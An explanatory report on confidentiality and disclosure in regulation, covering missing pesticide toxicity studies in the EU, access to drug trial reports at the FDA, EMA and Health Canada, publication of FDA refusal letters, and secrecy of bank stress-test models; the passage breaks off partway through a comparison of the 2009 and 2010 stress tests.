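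EFSA concluded that chlorpyrifos did not meet the EU's criteria for approval, and the EU withdrew it in 2020. The re-analysis was only one of the reasons. The experts also could not rule out that chlorpyrifos damages DNA, and the companies had not run a test that Spain had proposed to help settle the question. EFSA wrote that this doubt alone prevented it from setting a safe dose. Studies of children had also linked exposure before birth to lower intelligence and attention problems. Chlorpyrifos might well have lost its approval without the re-analysis, but the experts would have had much less reason to reject the laboratory's conclusion about the lower doses.

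EPA had reviewed the study as early as 1998. Its reviewers called the averaging an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data", and in 2000 they found harm at the middle dose. They would not call the lowest dose safe because they had no brain measurements for it. But EPA apparently never asked the manufacturer to correct the report, and fifteen years later the manufacturer submitted the same conclusions in Europe.

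Two regulators had the full study, but Spain accepted the laboratory's interpretation and EPA did not pursue all the faults it found. Both also had much more to read. For the EU's review of chlorpyrifos alone, the manufacturer submitted 100 unpublished studies of toxicity and metabolism, probably tens of thousands of pages. An outside scientist can spend months on one organ in one study, as others have done with drug trials.

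### Studies missing from the EU's files

Mie and Rudén next looked for studies that companies had left out of their EU applications. They had learned of one in March 2022, a 2001 test of glyphosate-trimesium, a form of the weedkiller no longer sold in the EU. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) reports that rat pups in the two higher-dose groups were 45–72% less active than the controls at 14 days old. The laboratory had dismissed the difference as incidental, but EPA had treated it as a real effect in 2005. EFSA confirmed that no EU application had included the study. The 2019 judgments that opened other glyphosate studies could not have made this one available, because EFSA did not have it.

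For *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023), they listed 35 studies of brain development that companies had submitted to EPA and checked for each one in the latest EU application for the same pesticide. Nine (26%) were missing, without any justification that they could find. Seven of the nine had affected EU regulation once officials obtained them, or might do so:

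| Pesticide | Effect of the missing study |
|---|---|
| Abamectin | EFSA based new, lower safe doses on it, which will limit some uses, for example on apples |
| Ethoprophos | Contributed to the EU's refusal to renew approval in 2019 |
| Pymetrozine | Contributed to its classification as suspected of harming reproduction |
| Fenamidone, fluazinam, glyphosate-trimesium, pyridaben | Could lower a safe dose or lead to a hazard classification |
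| Fenamiphos | None |
| Buprofezin | Unknown |

Apple growers in northern Italy use fluazinam heavily. Researchers surveyed 24 playgrounds near orchards and vineyards there and found fluazinam on the grass at 12 of them in summer. The missing study dated from 2005, so regulators judged such exposure without it for well over a decade.

EU officials had assessed the "missing" ethoprophos study in 2005. They noted no effect on the pups' behaviour, although EPA's reviewers found one at every dose. A different company applied for renewal in 2016 and left the study out. Mie and Rudén could not tell whether the original owner had failed to pass it on or the new applicant had failed to submit it.

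The 26% is a rough figure and covers only brain-development studies. The true share may be higher, because the comparison could not detect studies that companies had kept from both EPA and the EU. But EU law does not require a brain-development study for every pesticide, and companies may be less likely to leave out a study that is required.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*, the companies said they had complied with the law, and some argued that they had no duty to submit the studies. They also disputed that the studies had led, or could lead, to tighter regulation. A European Commission spokesperson said that applicants had clearly been required to submit all adverse data since 2013, and that companies had been required to report new adverse data since 1991.

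It therefore matters who decides whether a result is adverse. The laboratory that tested glyphosate-trimesium saw the fall in activity and decided that it meant nothing. For six of the nine studies, Mie and Rudén could compare the dose the laboratory considered safe with the dose a regulator considered safe. The regulator's dose was lower in four. In a fifth the doses were the same, but the regulator found a more serious effect. If companies have to report only the results they consider adverse, regulators will not see the results on which the two are most likely to disagree.

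### Why the gaps were hard to notice

Leaving a study out of an application hides it from the regulator as well as the public, whereas a confidentiality claim hides it only from the public, so stricter rules on confidentiality claims would not have put any of the nine studies into the EU's files.

But secrecy makes omissions harder to detect. A study that a company never submitted leaves no trace in the file, not even a blacked-out page. There was no public list of the tests companies had commissioned, and EU regulators had no systematic way to learn what an applicant had left out. Mie and Rudén found the gaps only because they had access to both information about the US studies and summaries of the EU applications. They had to exclude any pesticide whose EU summary was unavailable.

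### The EU's register of studies

The EU has since created a list of commissioned studies, though not a fully public one. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), it works as follows:

1. A company that commissions a study to support an application must promptly tell EFSA the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the starting and planned completion dates.
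2. If the laboratory is in the EU, it must separately report the same study and name the company that ordered it.
3. When the company applies, regulators compare the application with the list. They reject it if the company has left out a listed study, or relied on an unlisted one, without a valid reason.
4. The company may correct the fault and apply again, but regulators wait six months before considering the new application.

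The second step is the strongest part of the design, because a company cannot hide a study done in the EU unless the laboratory also breaks the law. Laboratories elsewhere are required to report studies only if their country has agreed to the requirement. The six-month wait is a real penalty for a company with a new product to launch, but a company with a very bad result might think hiding it is worth the risk.

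Companies are using the system. EFSA (2024) counted 26,473 notified studies from March 2021 to November 2024, of which about 18,000 concerned pesticides. It received 286 pesticide applications in that time and accepted 182 as admissible. But applications can fail or wait at this stage for many reasons, and EFSA did not say how many failed because a study was missing. That number would be much better evidence that the check works.

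The register also has a gap because the duty to notify covers only studies meant "to support an application", so a company need not report a test that it regards as research. CLE (2022), the pesticide industry's European association, said some notifications were late because companies had begun the studies as research and only later needed them for an application. It also cited technical faults and human error. The explanation about research is plausible, but a company could also call a study research and wait for the result before deciding whether to notify it.

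Outsiders cannot look for such cases, because EFSA publishes a notification only after it has received the matching application and decided what to disclose from the studies. If a company sees a bad result and never applies, the entry stays secret. Even national regulators may be unable to see it. At EFSA's *35th Pesticide Steering Network meeting* (2026), Belgium described a request for emergency use of spirotetramat, an insecticide whose makers had stopped seeking EU approval. Belgium wanted to know whether a company had found something worrying before it gave up. The register could not have helped, because the rules did not yet apply to that substance. Belgium asked whether it could consult the register in similar cases, and EFSA replied that it would probably need legal advice first.

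The larger limitation is that the rule covers only studies commissioned or carried out after 27 March 2021. When Mie and Rudén wrote in 2023, only 4 of the EU's 318 conventional pesticide ingredients had first been approved in the previous five years. Renewals rely mostly on old studies, so regulators will depend for many years on tests that nobody had to register. To find studies missing from companies' applications, Mie and Rudén suggest that regulators compare the applications with laboratories' lists of past studies. Government inspectors already visit these laboratories and can ask for the lists.

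The checks happen when a company applies, and applications may become rarer. The European Commission has proposed approving many pesticide ingredients without a time limit and selecting some for periodic review. Parliament and the member states had not adopted the plan by May 2026. Germany told the same meeting that checking notifications had made applications more demanding to take in, and EFSA was exploring how to automate some of the work.

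The EU is nevertheless extending the duty to notify studies to other chemicals. According to the European Parliament's summary of a new law, companies will have to notify studies they commission for a risk or safety assessment under a range of chemical laws, even when they are not preparing an application. That wording gives companies less room to describe a safety test as research. The starting date is 2 November 2027, according to the trade website ChemRadar.

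## Drug approval: what full trial reports showed that summaries did not

Drug regulators have usually had more complete files than European pesticide regulators, who never received some of the brain studies that companies had sent to the EPA. A company seeking US approval for a medicine must report its trials to the FDA, whatever the results. For decades the FDA kept most of this material to itself. Doctors relied on medical journals, where companies and their academic partners largely decided which results to submit.

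### What the regulator receives

A company documents each trial at three levels of detail. Before the first patient enrols, it writes a protocol that sets out how many patients the trial needs, what the doctors will measure, and which measurement, called the primary outcome, will decide whether the drug worked. After the trial, it writes a clinical study report, a full account that often runs to thousands of pages and describes patients who died or suffered serious harm. The most detailed records are the patient-level data, including the forms that doctors filled in at each visit. A journal article condenses all this into about ten pages.

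The protocol is especially useful for catching selective reporting. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that the FDA receives the protocol before the trial starts, so a company cannot later hide the trial from the agency or switch to a more flattering outcome. FDA statisticians also routinely re-analyse patient-level data, whereas the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, has traditionally worked from the clinical study reports.

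When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its own reviewers' assessments with some redactions, but not the company's clinical study reports. In 2018 it asked companies to volunteer parts of their reports for publication. Only one company had taken part, with the cancer drug Erleada, when the FDA ended the experiment in 2020.

The FDA released much less about drugs it had turned down. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025), the agency did not publish a refusal letter, even in redacted form, unless it later approved the drug. It treated the mere existence of an unapproved application as confidential commercial information.

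### The 1983 ruling on eye lenses

The legal basis for withholding safety data came from a dispute about the artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. In 1979 the Health Research Group, part of the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked the FDA for several thousand reports of adverse reactions to the lenses, and related summaries and correspondence. Manufacturers were already selling the lenses while the FDA studied whether they were safe. The agency withheld the records as trade secrets, under a definition covering almost any unpublished information that gave a business an advantage.

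The D.C. Circuit rejected that definition of a trade secret in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983). It adopted a narrow one, limited to ways of making a product, and held that reports of injured patients fell outside it. The FDA's rule now largely follows the narrow definition.

The Health Research Group still failed to obtain most of the documents. The court held that safety data are commercial information because a manufacturer needs them to win approval. Under the test that courts then applied in FOIA cases, the FDA could therefore withhold the data if release would cause substantial competitive harm. The manufacturers had submitted a long expert report arguing that release would give rivals the benefit of their research for free. The group disputed this but did not present its evidence in the form the court's rules required. The judges sent seven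 documents back for another look and let the FDA withhold the rest.

One limit in the ruling could have helped later requesters. The court counted only harm from competitors using the information, not harm from embarrassing publicity. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction for pesticide data a year later. But a company could usually argue that a bad result was also useful to rivals, and few requesters could afford an expert to contradict it.

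### Antidepressants as the FDA saw them

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and several colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials with the published accounts. They identified all 74 trials, involving 12,564 patients, that companies had registered with the FDA to support approval of 12 drugs. Colleagues had obtained the FDA's reviews of the eight older drugs through FOIA, and the agency had posted its reviews of the other four online. The researchers then searched the medical literature for an article matching each trial.

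The counts, which *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises, were:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who had read every article would have found 48 of 51 trials positive (94%), while the FDA had found 38 of 74 positive (51%).

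Publication also inflated the drugs' average advantage over a placebo by about a third, from 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data to 0.41 in the journals. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, but by less, and a doctor needs to know the size of the benefit when weighing a drug against its side effects or against psychotherapy.

The 11 negative trials that were published as positive are harder to detect than the missing ones, because someone reading only the journal article would have seen a properly conducted trial with a good result. In a later set of 105 trials, which included these 74, researchers found ten negative trials that authors had made positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or by switching primary and secondary ones. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* notes that nobody could have known this without the FDA's reviews.

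The comparison cannot show who was responsible for the missing articles. Companies may not have written them, or journals may have rejected them because the results were dull. The FDA's reviews also contain summaries, so the researchers could not re-examine individual patients' data.

When Turner and colleagues repeated the work on four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, they found that reporting had improved. Journal articles accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. Six were unpublished, and two appeared only in a combined analysis that used a different statistical method and reported a positive result. The published literature overstated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the overstatement almost vanished when the researchers counted only doses the FDA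 had clearly approved.

Four drugs are a small sample, and all the inaccurate reporting concerned two of them. But new rules probably helped. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that the researchers had not registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required companies to register trials and post basic results. The law's effect would be clearer if the government had enforced it. By the time of the 2022 paper, companies and universities could have been fined more than $5 billion for missing results, but the government had collected nothing.

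### Tamiflu and the eight unpublished trials

Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, against an influenza pandemic, partly because they expected it to prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. In 2006 reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, supported the claim that the drug prevents complications such as pneumonia. Their main evidence was a single article that combined ten Roche-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in journals.

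In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane's review of the flu drug Tamiflu relied on an article that pooled ten trials, eight of which the reviewers had never seen. The reviewers asked the article's authors for the data, and the authors referred them to Roche, the drug's manufacturer. Roche offered access if the reviewers signed a confidentiality agreement, but they refused because it would have barred them from revealing even that the agreement existed. An evaluator who signed such a contract could have checked the article's claim but could not have told readers how, or disclosed that the manufacturer had set terms.

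The reviewers withdrew their support for the claim about complications because they did not have the full reports. The EMA released parts of the reports in 2011. Roche handed over the complete reports in 2013, after a long public campaign by the reviewers and the medical journal *BMJ*.

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), by Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, was based on clinical study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. In adults, oseltamivir shortened the time until symptoms first eased by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but most trials had not required an X-ray or another firm diagnosis, and the benefit disappeared in trials that used a more detailed definition. The drug also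 caused nausea and vomiting.

From the full reports, the reviewers learned how each trial had defined and recorded pneumonia, which the combined article had not explained. Weaknesses in those definitions and records changed their assessment more than any hidden bad results did.

Access to detailed trial records did not settle whether the drug reduced hospital admissions. In 2015, researchers using patient-level data and funding from Roche reported in *The Lancet* that it did among people with confirmed influenza. But the trials contained few admissions, so small differences in method could change the answer. In 2023, another group combined Roche's clinical study reports, from an open database kept by the *BMJ*, with newer trials. Their analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, again found no significant reduction. Since all three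 groups had detailed records, other scientists could at least trace why they disagreed.

### Study 329

Outsiders got closer to individual patients' data in the case of paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil and Seroxat. In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), gave 275 adolescents with depression paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant for eight weeks. A 2001 journal article presented paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents released in litigation showed that a medical communications company had drafted the article from a summary of the trial report, and that the named academic authors had limited influence on it.

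New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. GSK settled the case by agreeing to post summaries of its trials online, and the full report of Study 329 later became public too. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues used the company's postings for *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014), which covered all GSK-sponsored, placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine, published or not.

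For the re-analysis of Study 329, which the *BMJ* published in 2015, seven researchers also wanted the original patient forms. GSK eventually let them read the forms through a remote computer screen. They spent about 1,000 hours examining the forms of 93 patients, or 34%. They could not easily search the forms or compare pages, so the company's method of protecting the data also limited how much they could check.

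"Restoring Study 329" found that paroxetine worked no better than the placebo. Scores on the trial's main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 2001 article had relied on outcomes that the protocol did not specify.

The patient forms mattered most for assessing safety. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes how the researchers reclassified some events that the company had recorded under milder terms, such as "mood lability" for what they judged to be suicidality. The original article had reported suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in 5 of the 93 patients on paroxetine, and the re-analysis found it in 11. The researchers could not have made that correction from the trial's tables alone, because the tables counted events under the company's terms.

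Classifying such events takes judgement, and the researchers had openly criticised the original article. They also chose some of the forms because they expected to find problems there, so the error rate in those forms is not a reliable estimate for the rest. But other scientists can check their classifications against the forms, which they could not do with the classifications made in 2001.

### What the FDA already knew

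In all three cases the FDA had known much of this for years. It had every antidepressant trial in its files and had judged about half of them not positive. Tamiflu's US label has never claimed that the drug prevents pneumonia, and it warns that nobody has shown the drug to prevent serious bacterial infections. In 2002 an FDA reviewer called Study 329 a failed trial, and the agency never approved paroxetine for adolescents.

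The harm fell on people outside the FDA. Doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, and many prescribed paroxetine to adolescents based on the 2001 article. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to criminal charges that included promoting paroxetine for patients under 18. Health ministries bought Tamiflu for a benefit that the FDA had not accepted.

Some of these people could have read the FDA's published reviews or the label, but few did, so secrecy is only part of the explanation. But people usually defend confidentiality by saying that one competent reader is enough, which is true only if everyone needs the same answer as the regulator. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, and two convincing trials can be enough for that even if three others failed. A doctor choosing among a dozen antidepressants needs to know the results of all five trials.

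### Europe and Canada open the files

The EMA once refused such requests too. In 2007 two Danish researchers asked for the trial reports on two slimming drugs, and the agency refused on commercial grounds. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, examined the reports and found no commercial secrets in them. In 2010 the EMA adopted a policy of releasing clinical study reports on request, after removing personal details and genuine commercial secrets.

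PTC Therapeutics then sued to stop the EMA from releasing the clinical study report on Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare muscle disease. MSD Animal Health and its affiliate Intervet sued to stop the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. The EMA had already redacted some passages, which in the Translarna report included laboratory methods, batch numbers, discussions with the FDA about the trial's design, and dates that might identify patients. The companies wanted the entire reports to be presumed confidential.

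Advocate General Hogan, a legal adviser to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), favoured the presumption of confidentiality. Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, writes that Hogan's opinion had surprised many observers. In January 2020 the court rejected the presumption and upheld both releases. A company must identify the passages it wants to protect and explain specifically how their release would harm it. It cannot rely on the general argument that the whole report was expensive and would be useful to others.

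In a 2019 case about food-stamp figures, the US Supreme Court made it easier for companies to keep trial reports from being released under freedom of information law. Whether information counts as confidential now depends largely on whether its owner customarily keeps it private, and companies do this with almost every page of an unpublished trial report.

The EMA also began to publish reports without waiting for a request. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, it posts the clinical reports submitted with new drug applications after it has decided on the applications. Anyone can read the reports on screen, and researchers who identify themselves can download them. Readers must agree not to use them to apply for approval of a medicine. Publication began in October 2016, but the agency suspended most of it in 2018, when Britain's departure from the EU forced the agency to move from London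 to Amsterdam. Except for reports on COVID-19 medicines, publication did not resume until 2023, and then only in stages.

In Canada, Peter Doshi, an American researcher who had worked on the Tamiflu review, asked the regulator, Health Canada, for trial reports on that drug, another influenza drug and three vaccines. Health Canada insisted that he first sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2018 a federal court found this unreasonable, because a 2014 law was meant to make safety information more open. Since March 2019, clinical information in a drug application has generally ceased to be confidential once Health Canada makes its final decision, even if it refuses the application. Companies can still protect information they did not use to support the application, and tests or methods that only they use.

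The European experience suggests that trial reports contain few real commercial secrets. The EMA reported that in the first year of publication, it released about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines, and only about 0.01% of the pages, or some 130, had commercial redactions. It had rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. The 0.01% excludes passages removed to protect patients. Companies often blacked out these passages instead of altering them in a way that kept the data useful.

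Only about 3,600 outsiders registered to use the material in that year, and they downloaded some 80,000 documents. Downloads are a poor measure of scrutiny, because a competitor or a curious student counts as much as a statistician who spends months on one trial. But a few readers can be enough to scrutinise a trial, as when seven people re-analysed Study 329.

### The FDA's refusal letters

When the FDA refuses a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems and often explaining how to fix them. Investors, doctors and trial participants usually learned about the refusal from the company.

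In 2015 FDA researchers, who could read the agency's letters refusing drugs, compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases. According to Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the press releases mentioned 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for refusal, about 14%. Companies announced nothing about almost one refusal in five (Bloomberg, 2025).

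A press release need not repeat every technical point, so the 14% figure may make the companies look worse than they were. But when the FDA had called for a new clinical trial, which can delay a drug by years, companies left this out about 40% of the time, as the FDA noted when it began to publish the letters. Anyone deciding whether to invest in the company or wait for the treatment would want to know about the new trial.

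In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, also favoured the idea but then dropped it. He later said the obstacle was the staff needed to redact the letters, not the industry's objections.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters in the name of "radical transparency". All of them concerned drugs it had since approved, and *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) found that most were already on the agency's website. The FDA made a larger change that September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. The law firm Arnold & Porter argued in *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) that this appeared to break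 the agency's own confidentiality rules.

The policy has been unstable since then:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | A law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and the FDA stopped publishing new letters |
| May 2026 | Marty Makary, the commissioner who had introduced the policy, left |
| July 2026 | The FDA confirmed the pause, then published 14 letters within days and announced that the pause was over |
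| 2 October 2026 | The FDA restated its commitment to openness about its decisions |
| 12 November 2026 | The trade press reported that the FDA appeared to have paused publication again |

The last report comes from Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. The FDA introduced the disclosure policy without changing its regulations, which made the policy easy to challenge and easy for a new commissioner to drop. Makary had asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. In July the administration gave notice of a rule to permit publication, and BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the rule was due in October. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*, the rule would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential.

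The petition asked the FDA to stop publishing the letters altogether. It also asked, more modestly, that the FDA warn a company before releasing its letter and allow ten days for objections. The second request seems fair, because if a hurried official misses a redaction, the information cannot be made confidential again. The EMA already asks companies to justify the redactions they want, but makes the final decision itself. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, recommends the same for the FDA, with reasons tied to specific pages and lines. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, reports that she also wants a deadline for publication, without which objections could become another cause of delay.

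Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* thought that companies had become more forthcoming about refusals since the FDA began publishing its refusal letters. This is plausible, because a misleading press release is risky when the letter may appear the same week. But the claim rests on the analysts' impressions, and confirming it would require repeating the 2015 comparison.

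### What release costs companies and patients

The industry's main argument is that confidentiality protects its investment. Trials are the most expensive part of developing a drug, and a rival can learn from a clinical study report which doses, patients and measurements worked. The request for PTC's report did come from another pharmaceutical company, according to European Biotechnology's *EU General Court rejects industry's confidentiality claims*.

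Other laws already protect much of that investment. A generic drug maker generally must wait five years in the United States, if the drug contains a new active ingredient, or eight years in the EU before using the original company's trials to seek approval. Patents often last longer. As with pesticides, protection is weakest in countries without such rules, where a rival might submit a downloaded report as its own evidence. The EMA's terms of use forbid this, but the agency would struggle to enforce them abroad.

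There is little evidence that release has damaged any company. PTC and MSD argued from what competitors might do, and the courts found their explanations too general. The petition over the FDA's letters is more specific. It lists passages that the petitioner says the FDA should have redacted from several published letters, including those to Lykos Therapeutics and Stealth BioTherapeutics. That shows careless redaction at most, since a rival would have to use the information to cause any damage. No company had sued by the time of the petition, nine months after the first letters appeared. This might mean that the harm was small, but companies also have good reason not to antagonise the agency that approves their products, which may be why the petitioner did not give its name.

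Some of the harm companies fear comes from losing investors' confidence, not from competitors. Under the 1983 ruling, that kind of harm was never a reason for secrecy. In BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures*, one adviser said that smaller firms want to control what investors hear. Capricor, whose treatment for muscular dystrophy the FDA had refused, complained that the agency published the refusal letter without warning and had misinterpreted the company's data. A company in that position can publish its own data in reply.

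The petition also cited the FDA's statement that publishing the letters would help other companies avoid the same mistakes. The petitioner argued that publication must therefore help competitors and harm the company that received the letter. The blogger learninghealthadam replied in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* that the letters are useful mainly because they show other developers how the FDA judges evidence, not because they reveal the company's private information. The FDA's reasoning cannot always be separated from that information, because the agency cannot criticise a trial's design without describing it, but an official can usually remove a manufacturing detail and leave the criticism intact.

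Patient privacy is a stronger argument for withholding data than the company's own interests. In a trial of a rare disease, a patient's age, country and date of a hospital stay might identify a child to a neighbour even after the name is removed. The EMA and Health Canada ask companies to keep the estimated chance of identifying any patient to 9% or less. Companies can meet that limit by deleting the descriptions of individual patients, but those descriptions are where a reader might notice that "mood lability" meant a suicide attempt.

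## Bank stress tests: secrets kept from the tested and secrets kept from the public

Makers of chemicals, pesticides and drugs mostly wanted regulators to keep the makers' information secret. Bank regulators also have secrets of their own, and in recent years the largest US banks have fought to have them disclosed.

In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result indicates whether the bank has enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tests the country's largest banks this way. It writes a scenario, with paths for unemployment, house prices and other variables, and uses statistical models to estimate its effect on each bank.

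A regulator can hide its stress-test models from banks so that they cannot tailor their holdings to the test, much as evaluators of AI models keep some test questions secret. It can also hide what it has learned about a bank from the public. Each practice needs its own justification, because the need to stop banks from tailoring their holdings is not a reason to hide a bank's weakness from its depositors.

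### How a bank can exploit a known model

Suppose a regulator's model assigns recession losses of 4% to asset A and 10% to asset B, but the true losses would be 12% and 10%. A bank that holds equal amounts of both, and learns the model's figures, can move everything into A:

| Holdings | Loss under the model | True loss | Loss the model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 7% | 11% | 4 points |
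| All A | 4% | 12% | 8 points |

If the bank has $100 billion of assets, it now needs $3 billion less capital to cover its measured loss, although a real recession would cost it $1 billion more. Its managers may not have intended to cheat. They may trust the regulator's figure, and asset A looks cheap to hold because it requires less capital. If many banks make the same move, they all become exposed to the asset whose risk the regulator has most underestimated.

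The true loss rises only because the model ranks the two assets in the wrong order. If A's true loss were 6%, the model would still be too optimistic, but the same move would cut the bank's true loss from 8% to 6%, and a regulator would welcome it. Disclosure is therefore most dangerous where the model is badly wrong, and the regulator doesn't know in advance where the model is badly wrong.

A regulator that never changes its model also gradually reveals it, even if banks learn only their total results. Suppose a bank has half its money in A and its measured loss is 7%. If it has three quarters in A the next year, and the regulator uses the same model and scenario, the loss is 5.5%. The bank can calculate the 4% and 10% loss rates from those two results. The Fed's models have far more variables, so a real bank would need many more results.

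### The published test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States once published a stress test in full. It covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market and that held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans in mid-2008. A 1992 law gave them a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base part of their capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO had to publish the test in enough detail for anyone with the relevant data to run it, and its acting director testified in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box".

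OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test, which came into force in 2002. Both companies passed comfortably in every quarter until the end of June 2008. That September the government took control of them as insolvent, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, used OFHEO's published equations to find out what had gone wrong. OFHEO had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and it never updated the figures while the test was in force. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. The three economists re-estimated the model every quarter on newer loans. They then added facts that OFHEO had left out, such as borrowers' credit scores. The table gives the results for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which caused most of the companies' losses:

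| Model | Estimated loss at the time of the rescue | When the loss first exceeded the legal minimum capital of 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% of the loans | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Same model, updated quarterly | 1.70% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with credit scores and other facts | About 3.70% | Near the end of 2007 |

Updating the model alone would have given about nine months' more warning. OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would rise slightly for two and a half years and then fall 11% from peak to trough. They actually fell almost 18%. With the actual prices and the fullest model, the test would have revealed a shortage of capital about two years before the rescue.

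Even that version would not have given an earlier warning, because the test counted only mortgages the companies already had. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007.

Publication was partly to blame for the outdated model. OFHEO had put every equation into a federal regulation, so it needed a formal public procedure for any important change. Frame and colleagues believe this discouraged it from trying. But the law had also restricted the scenarios, and the companies were politically powerful. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and would probably also have resisted a secret model that demanded more capital.

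The case is better evidence that a published model can become outdated than that firms will exploit one. The economists argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise, gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management, and would have let them take risks that the model measured badly. But they do not show that the companies chose particular loans because the model measured their risk badly.

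Publication also produced little useful scrutiny in time. OFHEO had disclosed its formulas, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not disclose the records of individual loans, so the economists had to use a commercial dataset for their later re-analysis. The companies had both the formulas and the data, so they could predict their capital requirements. Most outsiders lacked the data to check whether those requirements were adequate.

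### What model secrecy costs

Keeping the regulator's model secret can make banks too cautious. Suppose a bank wants to lend to small businesses and guesses that the model will assign those loans a loss between 5% and 15%. If the bank can absorb a loss of only 10%, it may refuse to lend, even though the model's actual figure is 6% and the loans would have been good for the economy.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) use a mathematical model to weigh this problem against gaming. They find that a regulator can encourage useful lending by making a secret test easier, but may still do better to disclose something, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital would do little damage. An easier test presumably does some harm when banks are eager for risk, because it lets through bad investments as well as good ones. The theory gives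 a regulator a reason to consider partial disclosure, but not an estimate of how much gaming or lost lending to expect from real banks.

Secrecy also protects the regulator from criticism. A secret model may be hard to game but still be wrong, and Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, complains that little is known about the accuracy of regulators' models because outsiders cannot verify them. Toxicologists had the same problem with chemical companies' summaries, though in this case the government holds the data.

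According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. For some years from 2019, it tried a compromise, disclosing some equations and key variables and showing how the models would treat hypothetical portfolios of loans. Banks could then see roughly which loans the Fed considered risky, but could not calculate their own results exactly.

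### Publishing the results in 2009 and 2010

The first big US stress test, in 2009, was an attempt to end a panic. Investors knew that some banks had huge losses but could not tell which, so they distrusted nearly all of them. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, was at the Treasury then, and recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) that officials wanted to reverse this loss of confidence. The government tested the 19 largest banks and published its estimates for each one.

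European supervisors tried something similar a year later, with much less success:

| | United States, May 2009 | Europe, July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 |
| Total shortage | About $75 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Detail published | Each bank's estimated losses by type of loan | Each bank's capital ratio, with much less detail on its loan losses |
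| Public money for banks that fell short | The Treasury had promised it in advance | Depended on each country's government |

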